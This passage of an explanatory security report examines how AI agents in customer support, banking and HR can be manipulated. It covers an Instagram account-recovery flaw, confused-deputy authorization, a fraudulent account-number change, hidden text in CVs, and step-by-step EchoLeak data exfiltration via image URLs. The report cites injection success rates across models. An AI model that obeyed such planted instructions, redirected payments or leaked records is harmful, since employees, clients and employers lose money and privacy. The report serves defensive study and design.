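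The Next Web argues that a human support agent would have verified the caller's identity. That probably gives humans too much credit, since the same article mentions attackers who bribed phone company employees to hand over customers' numbers. Software differs mainly in scale, because a dishonest or careless employee handles a limited number of calls, while Meta's system made the same mistake for thousands of accounts.

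Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password at login, stopped the attack. Quartz (2026) reported early on that the flaw bypassed it, but Meta wrote in its letter that attackers could log in only if the owner had not enabled it. The hackers also told their Telegram followers that their method failed on accounts that had it. Meta and the hackers had opposite interests, so their agreement is fairly convincing. The second factor worked because Instagram asked for it after the reset, in a step that neither the chat nor the bug could skip.

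This protection depends on what else the support agent can do. Meta's *Customer support* page lists both resetting passwords and setting up two-factor authentication among the assistant's abilities. Setting it up is fairly harmless, but people who lose their phones will ask support to turn it off. If the agent can do that based on the same conversation it relies on to reset a password, the second factor adds no protection.

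### A formal test for the confused deputy

Siu and colleagues give a formal version of the confused deputy that Hardy's compiler illustrated. Write R for the set of permissions, so that (a, b) ∈ R means that a may access b. An agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a target for a user and

(user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R.

The user has no permission for the resource, but the agent does, so the action goes through. In their example, an employee with no access to the human resources database asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The agent has access for its administrative work, so it runs the query.

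In the Instagram case, the user is the attacker and the target is the victim's password reset. The attacker had no right to reset that password. The recovery system could reset it, and it used Meta's authority to send the attacker the means to do so. Because the test treats the chatbot and the code behind it as one agent, all the conditions hold whether the attacker fooled the model or the code skipped a comparison.

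However, Siu and colleagues assume that the system has already authenticated the user, so the employee in their example really is that employee. The Instagram attacker had not logged in and was pretending to be someone else. If a program runs the test on the name the attacker gave, the request passes, because the account's owner may reset the password. The test catches the attack only if the program runs it on what the person has proved, which in this case was control of an unrelated mailbox.

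Account recovery makes it unusually hard to identify the user, because honest users have lost their normal proof of identity and attackers never had it. A support agent that handles refunds for logged-in customers has an easier job, because the login already identifies them. It only has to make sure that the customer's identity affects what it does.

### Checking the tool but not the request

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes two controls that developers often confuse. Capability gating determines which tools an agent has, such as whether it can issue refunds at all. Per-call authorization determines whether the agent may issue a particular refund, given the amount, the account and the person it is acting for. Many agents lack per-call authorization, at least by default.

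Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services. All three had capability gating, but by default none checked the values in each call against a policy before running it. LangChain looks up the tool the model selected, usually checks that the inputs have the right form, which an attacker's account number would also have, and runs the tool. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer restrict the types of action and the permissions of the underlying key, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies.

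To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic built a mock shop in LangChain and fed it a fixed model output containing a call to change the shop's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain executed the call. Mellafe Zuvic then sent the same call through ScopeGate, a checking program written for the study, which blocked it because the attacker's account was not on the shop's list of verified accounts. ScopeGate also blocks calls to any tool not in its policy, payments above a ceiling, and calls that cause an error during checking. For some actions it also requires a unique key, to limit accidental or malicious repeats.

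ScopeGate stopped all 48 hand-written attempts to get around it, including some that used account names with invisible characters. It also stopped all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that saw the reason for each refusal and could adjust. It allowed all ten legitimate calls. These are small tests by the person who built the program, and the basic result follows from the design, because ScopeGate checks calls against a list and persuasion doesn't affect that check. The tests are more useful for finding mistakes in the code. An early version accepted a payment whose amount was NaN ("not a number"), because it checked only whether the amount was greater than the limit, and that comparison is always false for NaN.

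The makers of the three products leave this check to the developer, so the gap isn't a hidden flaw in them. But a developer who gives a support agent a refund tool and accepts the defaults may have built a confused deputy. The audit doesn't cover Meta's software, so it can't explain the Instagram bug.

A better model helps more against hidden instructions than it would have on Instagram. Mellafe Zuvic also reports a test of 27 models with injected text that presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. Results varied widely within each group, and one flagship, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, never attempted it. Mellafe Zuvic infers from prices that companies have a reason to choose cheap models for customer service, which involves many routine conversations,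 but does not report which models any company uses.

### Checking the customer's own rights

The fix is to have ordinary code check each action the model proposes against the requesting customer's rights before the action is carried out. The code must get those rights from records that the model can't write to. Mellafe Zuvic adds that the rights should stay fixed for the whole conversation. Otherwise an attacker who controls the model's output could first change the rights and then request an action that they allow.

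ScopeGate's published procedure keeps one list of acceptable values for each tool. This works for a shop with a single payout account. A support agent with a million customers would need a separate list for each customer, because a single list of every customer's verified bank account would let one customer's refund go to another customer's account. The code therefore has to establish who is asking, load that person's rights and ignore any identity that the model supplies.

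For password resets, the simplest safe design gives the model no way to choose the email address. The tool accepts a username and sends the link to the address already on file, so only the account owner gets the email, however an attacker phrases the request. Meta says it will add a similar safeguard before relaunching its tool, by making the system compare the supplied address with the account's existing information before any reset begins.

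That comparison protects the account only if the address on file belongs to the real owner. In their video, the attackers asked to link a new address to the account. If an agent can do that for a stranger, the new address is on file by the time the reset begins, and the comparison succeeds. Adding an address therefore has to require at least as much proof as resetting the password. It would also help to send a warning to the old address and wait a few days before the new one can receive a reset link, so that the real owner has time to object. This would slow recovery for honest people who have lost their old mailbox, which was one of the problems that Meta wanted the tool to solve.

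Refunds need a slightly different rule, because support staff can often give customers money they aren't owed. The code can check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that refunds don't exceed what the customer paid, and that the money goes back to the original card. It can't determine whether a complaint is sincere, so a customer may still talk the model into an undeserved refund, but they will get back at most what they paid for the order.

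## Agents for bank employees and the evidence on human insiders

Many bank employees can move other people's money as part of their job, and an agent that acts for one of them inherits that ability. Researchers were studying how human insiders misuse it long before such agents existed, and their results help estimate how much a manipulated agent could cost a bank and how long the bank might take to notice.

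### What dishonest insiders took

*Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) examined 80 fraud cases, 67 committed by insiders and 13 by outsiders, for the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers started from US Secret Service files and added court records, press reports and interviews with investigators. Each insider case had to involve a US organisation and some use of information technology, with reliable proof of the crime and enough detail to analyse. These criteria excluded many tellers who had simply taken cash from a drawer.

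All but one of the 67 insider cases ended in a finding of guilt, so the sample leaves out frauds that nobody discovered or that employers preferred not to prosecute. It probably overrepresents large losses, because employers are more likely to call the police about those. The study also has no comparison group of honest employees with the same access, so it can show what the thieves took but not how likely an accountant or a manager is to steal.

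The researchers knew the job of 61 of the insiders:

| Group | People | Mean loss | Median loss | Mean duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 31 | $1,502,736 | $200,106 | 33 months |
| All non-managers | 30 | $287,792 | $112,188 | 18 months |
| Accountants | 6 | $472,096 | not given | 41 months |
| Customer service staff | 14 | $191,338 | not given | 10 months |
| Technical staff | 4 | $104,430 | not given | 26 months |
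| Analysts | 3 | $54,785 | not given | 20 months |

(The last four groups are all non-managers.)

Managers caused a mean loss about three times that of accountants, but the study's summary suggests that accountants did more than twice as much damage as managers. The summary gives a mean loss for accountants ($472,096) but mistakenly describes the median losses for managers ($200,105) and non-managers ($112,188) as losses "on average". The detailed chart shows that these two figures are medians.

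One very large case inflates the managers' mean. If that case was the $28 million fraud the researchers describe as their largest, the other 30 managers took about $620,000 each on average, which is still more than the accountants did. The accountants' figure comes from only six people.

### Reach over money and rank

Managers caused larger losses than non-managers by either measure, so rank has some predictive value, but it leaves a lot unexplained. Among non-managers, accountants took more than four times as much as technical staff, who often had deeper access to computer systems. Accountants could transfer funds and were frequently the only people checking the accounts. Most insiders didn't need technical skill. In 57 of the 80 cases, the offender used authorised access or got around a procedure by non-technical means, such as delivering altered bank statements by hand.

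In one case, an accounting firm made an employee solely responsible for the books of two clients. She added a fake employee to one client's payroll and paid herself through it for six years, taking more than $100,000. She wasn't senior, but she could create a payee and pay it without anyone else checking.

This suggests that access to money, combined with a lack of supervision, predicts damage better than job title does. The data can't show which matters more, because managers tend to have wider access and less supervision as well as higher rank. The breakdown by job is also weak evidence, because Cummings and colleagues left out three non-managers whose jobs had too little in common. Subtracting the listed groups from the total for non-managers implies that these three took about $850,000 each, much more than the accountants did.

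Whatever the evidence on human insiders shows, a user's seniority is probably a poor guide to the risk their agent poses. A bank that ranked its agents by seniority would rate a director's agent that reads market reports as riskier than a junior clerk's agent that can release payments, even though the clerk's agent could lose millions in an afternoon.

The median loss was $52,339 in cases that involved personal information and $186,000 in the others. These are the victim organisation's losses in dollars. They leave out most of what a customer suffers when someone sells their identity, so they understate the danger of agents that can only read customer records.

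### How employers found out

Among the frauds for which Cummings and colleagues knew the method of detection, audits detected 41%. Customer complaints, suspicious co-workers and other non-technical means detected another 39%, and fraud-monitoring software detected 6%. In almost half of the 80 cases, the files did not record how the fraud was detected, so the 6% is probably two or three frauds.

Monitoring software may work better than these cases suggest. The researchers point out that software may have stopped other frauds before they caused a loss, and those would never have reached the Secret Service. The cases are also at least 14 years old, and banks' monitoring has presumably improved since.

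Auditors had plenty of time to catch these insiders. On average, an insider worked for more than five years before starting to steal, and the fraud then went undetected for almost 32 months. Frauds that lasted at least 32 months involved an average of 58 separate thefts, excluding one case with 756, and each theft gave auditors another chance to detect the fraud. If an attacker uses an agent to make one large transfer, auditors can trace the money the following quarter, but the audit won't recover it.

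### Deceived employees and manipulated agents

A manipulated agent is more like an unintentional insider than like the people in that study, who meant to steal. *Analysis of Unintentional Insider Threats Deriving from Social Engineering Exploits* (Greitzer, Strozer and colleagues, 2014) defines an unintentional insider as a current or former employee, contractor or business partner who has or had authorised access to an organisation's network, systems or data and who, by acting or failing to act without malicious intent, unwittingly causes harm or substantially raises the probability of serious harm later.

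An employee who uses an agent can meet all four parts of the definition, although the agent itself fails the first because it is software. A clerk who lets an agent read clients' emails and prepare payments does not intend to harm the bank, but may have made a serious loss more likely without realising it.

Both cases involve the same access and much of the same deception. Greitzer and colleagues focus on social engineering, in which an outsider manipulates people into harmful actions. They describe multi-stage attacks, where information from one deception makes the next more convincing. An attacker could use an agent at either stage, for example by first getting it to reveal which suppliers a client pays and when, and then using those details in a fraudulent request.

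People and models are also both much more likely to fall for a better attack. In most of the phishing experiments that Greitzer and colleagues reviewed, between 3% and 11% of people responded to the fake email. In one experiment with 487 students at Indiana University, 72% did, which the reviewers suspect was because the email was more sophisticated. A bank that tested its staff only with ordinary phishing emails would badly underestimate how many would respond to a skilled attacker.

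Agents differ from human insiders in motive. Some of the fraudsters in the 2012 study had money problems, and Cummings and colleagues recommend that employers look for unexplained wealth when they re-check staff. An agent has no debts or spending to check. A long record of good behaviour is also less reassuring in an agent than in an employee, because an agent that has handled 10,000 honest emails correctly may still follow instructions in the first hostile one.

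Agents also lack a human insider's fear of punishment. Courts sent the fraudsters in the study to prison for an average of 2.3 years, and a potential thief can take that into account. Even an honest clerk has a reason to double-check a strange request, since they could be fired for a bad mistake. The threat of dismissal doesn't give an agent the same reason to check. The attacker still risks prosecution, but may be anonymous and in another country.

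An agent can act much faster than most of these thieves did. A human insider usually takes small amounts to avoid attention, but an outsider who temporarily controls an agent has good reason to take as much as possible before someone notices. The attacker may still go slowly, for example by diverting many payments that are each too small to trigger a review. A bank therefore needs to limit the total an agent can send in a day as well as the size of each payment.

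### How breach statistics count insiders

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, found internal actors in 12% of about 22,000 breaches, down from 18% a year earlier. The share was also 12% among the 1,300 breaches in finance and insurance, according to Verizon's *Executive Summary*.

"Internal" covers employees, independent contractors, interns and other staff. Former employees count as external, although Cummings et al. and Greitzer et al. both include them among insiders. The 12% includes both honest mistakes and deliberate acts. Deliberate misuse was probably a small part of it, because Verizon's "privilege misuse" category made up only 3% of breaches.

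These definitions exclude most deceived employees from the 12%. If a criminal tricks a clerk into giving up a password, the breach counts as external because the criminal is the actor behind it. The clerk's part is counted separately, under the unintentional "human element", which was present in 62% of all breaches and 65% of those in finance. An attack through a manipulated agent would presumably count as external too. A bank that looked only at the internal share would therefore underestimate how often attackers exploit its employees' access.

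Verizon also counts an event as a breach only if someone confirms that data reached an unauthorised party. A payment to the wrong account that leaked no data wouldn't qualify, so the figures are more useful for thinking about stolen records than about stolen money.

### A changed account number

Suppose a payments clerk at a commercial bank uses an agent to read business clients' instructions and prepare transfers. A construction company emails the bank, asking it to pay $480,000 to a steel supplier. An hour later, an attacker who has broken into the company's mailbox sends another email in the same thread, saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. The agent puts the new number into the transfer and sends the transfer to a second employee for approval.

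Many people can put text in front of this agent, which uses the clerk's credentials. The attacker could have used any client's mailbox or placed the new number in a supplier's invoice.

With those credentials, the agent can open the payment instructions of every client the clerk serves and prepare a transfer for any of them. It can't release the money, so it can't move the $480,000 as long as the second employee actually decides whether to approve the transfer rather than just clicking.

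If the second employee approves, the transfer looks normal to the bank and the client. The supplier will probably be the first to notice, when the invoice is overdue, perhaps 30 days later. By then the attacker will have moved the money to another account. The clerk's bank can ask the receiving bank to return it, but there may be nothing left to return.

Consumer refund rules don't protect a construction company. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs most business wire transfers in the United States. Broadly, the bank bears the loss from a payment its client didn't authorise, but the client may bear it if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the client had agreed to. If the agreement required a phone call to confirm new account details and nobody made the call, the bank will probably have to pay.

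Criminals used this fraud, known as business email compromise, against human clerks long before clerks had agents. It doesn't need hidden text or a command to ignore earlier instructions. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes attacks that switch the agent to a different action from attacks that falsify a detail of the action the user wanted. In its example of the second kind, a user asks an agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner, and a fake correction changes the total. The agent uses the right tool and pays the right person, but sends the wrong amount. The fraud against the construction company falsifies the account instead of the amount.

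An attacker can also hide the change from human readers. *A2AS* (2025) describes an invoice that looks legitimate but contains hidden instructions for an employee's assistant to replace the supplier's account number. An employee who opened the invoice would see the correct number. Comparing the prepared transfer with the visible invoice would reveal this attack, but not the one in the plain email, where the visible number is the attacker's.

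Better detection of suspicious wording won't solve this. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) gives rules for writing test emails, including invoice and payment follow-ups, in pairs of one attack and one harmless message. The two must match in tone and structure and differ by no more than 15 words in length, and the attack should be good enough to deceive a careful human reader. A fact about the world, such as whether the supplier really changed banks, separates the two messages. Someone has to check that fact with another source, for example by calling the supplier on a number the bank already had.

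Comparing an invoice's bank account number with the one on file would at least reveal a mismatch, but an attacker may be able to persuade the agent to ignore it. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) includes a test in which an agent checking invoices for fraud should flag any whose account number doesn't match the supplier's record. The attacker plants a note saying that certain mismatches are left over from a bank migration and that the agent can close them. Companies do change banks and write notes like this. As with a support agent's refunds, the comparison belongs in ordinary code that the agent can't overrule.

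### Two people for one payment

The example includes a second employee because of separation of duties, the rule that no single person should be able to complete a sensitive action. In payments, one person (the "maker") enters a transfer and another (the "checker") approves it. Very large transfers may need a third person.

Cummings and colleagues recommend the rule, and their cases help explain why it works against thieves. Only four of the 67 insiders are known to have conspired with another employee, although the files were unclear in 14 cases. To get a payment past an honest checker, a thief has to deceive or recruit that person, and anyone the thief tries to recruit might report the attempt.

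Against deception, the benefit depends on whether the checker looks at anything new. The chance that a fraudulent payment gets through is

P(agent accepts it) × P(checker misses it, given that the agent accepted it).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent accepts 5% of fraudulent account changes. If the checker calls the supplier and misses only 10% of those, 0.5% of fraudulent changes get through. If the checker instead reads the agent's summary, which lists the new account as "updated by client", the checker may miss 80%, and then 4% get through. The bank has two signatures either way, but with the summary it has hardly more protection than the agent alone provides.

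A Citibank payment in August 2020 showed that even three people can miss the same error. The bank was administering a loan to Revlon, the cosmetics company, and meant to send Revlon's lenders about $7.8 million in interest. Its software required staff to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and then direct the principal to an internal account so that it wouldn't leave the bank. To do that, they had to tick three boxes and enter the internal account beside each, but they ticked only one. As a result, Citibank sent the lenders almost $900 million, nearly all of it the bank's own money.

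The trial court found that a contractor in India entered the payment, a second contractor checked it, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. All three believed that the single box was enough. The software warned that funds would leave the bank, but it didn't show the amount, and the staff expected the interest to leave. Citibank discovered the mistake the next day. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and in February 2021 the court ruled that they could. An appeals court reversed that ruling in September 2022, more than two years after the payment.

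The Citibank case involved no attacker and no AI agent, but it is relevant because the three reviews weren't independent. All three people misread the same screen in the same way, so the third reviewer added very little. A reviewer who saw only the total about to leave the bank and the $7.8 million that was due could have seen that something was wrong without knowing what the boxes on the screen meant.

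Agents could make this problem worse. If the maker and the checker both use agents built on the same model, one email may mislead both, so an attacker may be able to defeat separation of duties without the accomplice a dishonest clerk would need. Using a different model for the checker's agent would help somewhat. It would help more to give the checker information from outside the email, such as the supplier account the client has paid for the past three years.

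### Tests on financial agents

The 5% in the example above may be too low or too high, depending on the model and the attacker. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated 31 financial workflows, including loan approvals, insurance claims and cross-border payments, with databases that the agent could change. The researchers ran 856 attacks against ten models, trying eight techniques on each of 107 weaknesses in the simulations. The average success rate ranged from 6.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50% for Qwen3-Max. At least one technique worked on 26% of the weaknesses with Haiku 4.5 and on 86% with Qwen3-Max.

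For payment and settlement tasks, the success rates were 8.9% and 41.1%. Most models did worse on insurance. Yang and colleagues suggest that insurance leaves more room for exceptions and urgent pleas, while lending follows clear numerical rules. This is plausible, but the evidence is shaky because their appendix lists an insurance claims task under lending and a cross-border payment task under securities.

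The attacks in *FinVault* are all direct. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, tested indirect injections on AgentDojo's banking tasks. These are customer tasks, such as paying a bill, but the hostile text reaches the agent the same way as in the clerk's case. The researchers pooled attacks from two automated methods and from seven human experts, who worked a total of 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000. They counted a case as lost if any attack in the pool succeeded.

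Attacks succeeded in 14.3% of cases against Claude Opus 4.7, 19.0% against GPT-5.5, and 100% against Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. They succeeded in 97.6% of cases against Haiku 4.5, even though it had the lowest average attack success rate in *FinVault* and fixed attacks had succeeded against it only 1.5% of the time across AgentDojo as a whole. A bank that chose its model from the *FinVault* results would have picked one of the worst available for reading clients' mail. Developers have since released stronger models than any of these.

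*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-4o was less susceptible to data-leaking attacks during transfers and payments than during other banking tasks. This result may not apply to attacks that redirect a payment. The paper also cites earlier findings that attacks work better when they resemble the user's real task, and a new account number in the middle of a payment resembles it very closely.

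Defences have produced mixed results on financial work. Yang and colleagues tried three filters, models that screen requests for attacks. The best, LLaMA Guard 4, caught 61% of the attacks but also flagged 30% of legitimate requests. A payments department that handles 1,000 genuine instructions a day would get about 300 false alarms, and its staff would soon learn to approve flagged requests without checking them. *FinHarness* (2026) describes a defence that gathers weak warning signs during a task, before the agent does anything irreversible. The defence cut the success rate of emotional manipulation by 43.8 percentage points and of fabricated documents by 25, but the success rate of direct injections rose by 16.7 points.

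Zhang and colleagues propose converting all untrusted text into images before the model reads it, because models are less likely to follow instructions in an image. With Haiku 4.5, this cut the share of lost cases from 97.6% to 9.5%. With Opus 4.7, the share fell only from 14.3% to 11.9%. The method doesn't help with documents that are already images, and many invoices arrive as scans. Models also make more mistakes when they read exact strings from images, so they could get an account number wrong even without an attack. Nor would the method help much with the construction company's email, which misleads the agent about a fact but contains no improper instruction.

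### What regulators expect

Financial regulators have started to address agents, so far mostly by applying existing duties to them. FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, first discussed the risks of AI agents in its annual oversight report on 9 December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA's *GenAI* page lists "Scope and Authority" as one of these risks, meaning that an agent may go beyond what its user authorised or intended. FINRA suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems, where to require human oversight, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions.

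In January 2026 Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, described the agents that firms were beginning to explore, including ones that execute trades and ones that run business processes across several systems with minimal human involvement. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* states that it creates no new requirements. Existing rules still apply, including the requirement that a firm have a reasonably designed supervisory system. If a firm's agent sent a client's money to a thief, the firm would have to explain why its supervision was reasonable.

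In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on managing AI risk, including risk from agents, at financial institutions. The guidelines would make boards and senior managers responsible for overseeing that risk and call for controls in proportion to it, such as human oversight. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority set out its own expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which also addresses technology providers and social media platforms. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the main message for firms, that regulatory obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. A UK bank that uses another company's agent therefore keeps its regulatory duties, although it can try to recover its losses from that company.

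FINRA's phrase "actual or intended" covers the clerk's case better than a check of permissions would. The agent had permission to enter a $480,000 transfer for the construction company, so a log of forbidden actions would be empty. But the clerk and the client intended to pay the steel supplier, and the payment went beyond that.

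## Agents for human resources staff

Human resources (HR) staff have to open documents from strangers, including CVs, references, doctors' notes and court orders about employees' wages. They can also open every employee's pay, health, disciplinary and bank records. An agent that helps with all of this work reads text from anyone who applies for a job, while holding credentials that give it access to every employee's file.

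Suppose an HR officer at a company of 1,000 people uses one agent to rank applicants, answer questions about personnel files and update payroll. The company also lets other employees ask questions using a shared version of the agent. An applicant might attack the agent to get a higher ranking, an outsider to steal records or wages, and a colleague to look up salaries they have no right to see.

| Question | Applicant | Outsider | Colleague |
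|---|---|---|---|
| Who can put text before the agent? | Anyone who applies for a job | Anyone who can send HR an email or a document | Any employee who can use the shared agent |
| Whose credentials does it use? | The HR officer's | The HR officer's | The employer's, through the shared agent's own account |
| What can the attacker reach? | The shortlist for one job | Files and bank details of 1,000 people | Whatever the shared agent can look up |
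| How soon would someone notice? | At the interview, or never | By payday for wages; perhaps never for copied files | Perhaps never, unless someone reads the logs |
| Can anyone undo the harm, and who pays? | The employer can reject the applicant, but a better one may have gone elsewhere | The employer still owes the wages; employees suffer from the disclosure | Nobody can undo it; the employees whose pay became known suffer |

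### Hidden text in CVs

Barach (2026) points out in *ResumeShield* that CV screening reverses the usual relationship between an assessor and the evidence, because the applicant supplies the document. An applicant can hide text from the recruiter in white or tiny type, as in the ShadowLeak email, and software will still pass it to the model.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real CVs held by hireEZ, a recruiting software company, for hidden text meant to manipulate AI screening. Their detector looks for text that a person could hardly see, then uses a language model to judge whether it is attempted manipulation or a formatting accident. It flagged 2,030 CVs, about 1%. More than 90% of these contained no instructions, only hidden skills, experience or other professional details. Based on the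 paper's figures, roughly one CV in 1,400 contained an explicit command to the screener.

Zhang and colleagues call their 1% estimate a conservative lower bound, but their manual checks suggest that about 14% of the flagged CVs were false positives. They also found nothing hidden in 100 unflagged CVs, but a sample that small can't rule out hidden text in up to about 3% of such CVs. The true share could therefore be slightly below 1% or as high as about 4%. In the data going back to 2019, the share rose from 0.6–0.8% to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% in late 2025. Applicants were hiding keywords before employers used language models, presumably to fool older software that searched for them.

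Adding one sentence to a CV can change its ranking considerably. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models rank pools of ten invented applicants for an IT support job. In some pools all ten had five years' experience, and in others half had ten years. They added either a compliment, that the candidate was exceptionally well qualified, or an order to treat the candidate as superior to all the others. When all ten had equal experience, the order raised a CV by an average of 4.1 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 with GPT-4o-mini. The compliment was just as effective with DeepSeek but raised a CV by only 0.6 places with GPT-4o-mini.

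Baxi and colleagues conclude that weaker applicants in the mixed pools can "occasionally" outrank stronger ones, but their DeepSeek results look worse than that. The hidden instruction raised the less experienced applicants by an average of 6.5 places. Five applicants in a pool of ten can't have an average rank below eighth, so each of them finished, on average, at 1.5 or better, ahead of nearly everyone with twice their experience. With DeepSeek, the advantage disappeared once about 80% of a pool of equally qualified applicants had added the same text. But if only 1% of real applicants hide text, a cheat in a pool of ten will usually be the only one.

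Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, tested attacks using 150 pairs of real job adverts and LinkedIn profiles. Models rated each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match, and an attack counted as successful if it raised the rating. On GPT-4o mini, hidden keywords succeeded 6.6% of the time, while hidden text claiming that the employer had relaxed the job requirements succeeded 97.5% of the time. Reasoning before answering made attacks much less effective. About 95% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5 mini at its minimal reasoning setting, compared with about 21% at its high setting.

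Three people with hiring experience also rated 61 of the pairs. They agreed on the exact rating for only 20, and 19 of those were rejections. Models rated these unsuitable candidates as a match 5.3% of the time without an attack and 42.2% of the time with one. The raters' disagreement helps explain why a manipulated ranking is hard to notice, since a recruiter who finds a surprising name near the top can easily attribute it to a difference of opinion.

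### Screening CVs more safely

Clear labels in the prompt make instructions inserted into CVs much less likely to succeed. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 CVs for 14 jobs. Instructions inside a CV succeeded about 96% of the time at first, but less than 6% once the prompt separated the CV from the screening rules and stated who could change those rules. Successful attacks could also make the model's stated reasons inconsistent with its decision, so reading only the explanation may mislead a recruiter. Barach's software uses similar labels and stopped every attack in a test on 104 invented documents, but this is weak evidence because the screener was a simple program written to obey only commands outside the labelled CV.

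A success rate just under 6% may be tolerable if the attackers are all job applicants. An employer with 10,000 applicants would receive about seven CVs with explicit commands, and probably none would succeed. The same rate is much less reassuring if the attacker wants personnel files. An outsider can apply 50 times under different names, and if each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, there would be a 95% chance that at least one succeeded.

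Defences can also hurt honest applicants. Mu and colleagues told a model to reject anyone who was trying to cheat, and the share of honest applicants it accepted fell from 46.2% to 33.7%. When they also trained the model to spot foreign instructions, the share fell to 26.8%. The figures apparently come from one small model, Qwen3 8B, so the drop may be smaller with other models.

General-purpose injection filters do badly on CVs because a hidden list of skills reads like a normal list of skills. Zhang and colleagues tried three filters. Two caught only 7% and 5% of the manipulated CVs, and the third caught 87% but also flagged nearly all the honest ones. Checking for text that people can't see works better, and would cost about $20 for all of the nearly 200,000 CVs.

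*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) instead describes ways to limit what one CV can affect. In the simplest and least safe design, a single model reads all the CVs together, so an applicant can write instructions that push rivals down as well as ones that raise their own ranking. The paper compares three alternatives:

- Similarity search picks the CVs closest to the job requirements without a language model reading them. The protection weakens if a model then summarises the top few.
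- A separate, isolated model reads each CV and fills in a fixed form, with entries such as years of experience, or gives a score. The system then ranks the forms or scores.
- For written comparisons, one model drafts a sentence with gaps, such as how many more years of experience the best candidate has, without seeing any CVs. Isolated models then extract the missing values.

All three designs still let applicants lie about themselves. If a CV contains ten years of invented experience in white text, the isolated model will enter ten years in the form. This is the most common kind of manipulation in the hireEZ data, so the designs fail to prevent much of the cheating. They do stop one applicant from interfering with another's ranking, and a model that can only fill in a form can't open a personnel file.

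### One email to an HR mailbox

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, showed how an outsider could steal records with one email. Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the emails and files that the employee can open. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, and its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the attack:

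1. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like an ordinary business request, so Microsoft's injection filter doesn't catch it.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question. Copilot retrieves the attacker's email along with internal documents.
3. Following the email's instructions, Copilot puts sensitive details from those documents into the web address of an image in its answer. It doesn't mention the email.
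4. The employee's software loads the image automatically through a Microsoft Teams service that its security settings trust. The request carries the details to the attacker's server.

The employee didn't have to click on anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers. EchoLeak therefore has no known victims, although Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10. (The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.)

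The same flaw is more dangerous in an HR mailbox because the attacker gets material that Copilot retrieved to answer the employee's question. A purchasing manager's question about office chairs may reveal what the company pays for them, while an HR officer who asks which employees are on long-term sick leave may expose documents containing diagnoses. The attacker can't choose the question, but HR staff ask questions like this as part of their job.

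HR staff also find it harder to keep hostile emails out. Microsoft's fixes reportedly included an option to stop Copilot from using external messages in some situations. A department that works mostly with internal documents might hardly notice, but a recruiter who turned the option on could no longer ask Copilot about emailed job applications.

### The danger of read-only access

Copilot leaked data because displaying an answer caused the employee's software to contact an outside server. As Reddy and Gujral note, Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, so an administrator checking its permissions might have considered it safe. An agent with read-only access is safe from this kind of theft only if its output has no route to the attacker, and designers may not know all the routes.

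When someone steals personnel records, the employer cannot reverse the harm, because nobody can make a stranger forget an employee's diagnosis or disciplinary record. Copying the records leaves them unchanged, so the employer may not learn about the theft until someone uses the information.

The people who suffer most are employees who never used the agent and are neither its principal nor the attacker. A shopper chooses an assistant and can disconnect it, but the 1,000 employees didn't choose the HR officer's agent and may not know that it exists. Strong passwords on their own accounts don't protect them. The HR officer might count as an unintentional insider, but the employees had no part in the mistake. Honest applicants who lose a place on a shortlist because of hidden text are in a similar position, and they will probably never find out why.

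The employer pays for the safeguards and saves time by using the agent, but much of the damage from a leak falls on its staff. An employer that counted only its own expected losses would therefore spend too little on protection.

An obvious precaution is to use separate agents, with separate credentials, for recruiting and for personnel records, since the agent that reads CVs doesn't need anyone's medical history. This removes the easiest route for an outsider. However, the agent that handles personnel files still has to receive outside documents such as doctors' notes and court orders, so the employer also needs to keep reading documents separate from taking actions.

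A ban on sending anything from a confidential file would go too far, however, because it would stop the agent from helping HR staff with many small tasks. For example, one test in *APPA* (2026) has an agent look up a new employee's "onboarding buddy" in a confidential HR file and email the name without revealing anything else from the file.

### What payroll access is worth to a thief

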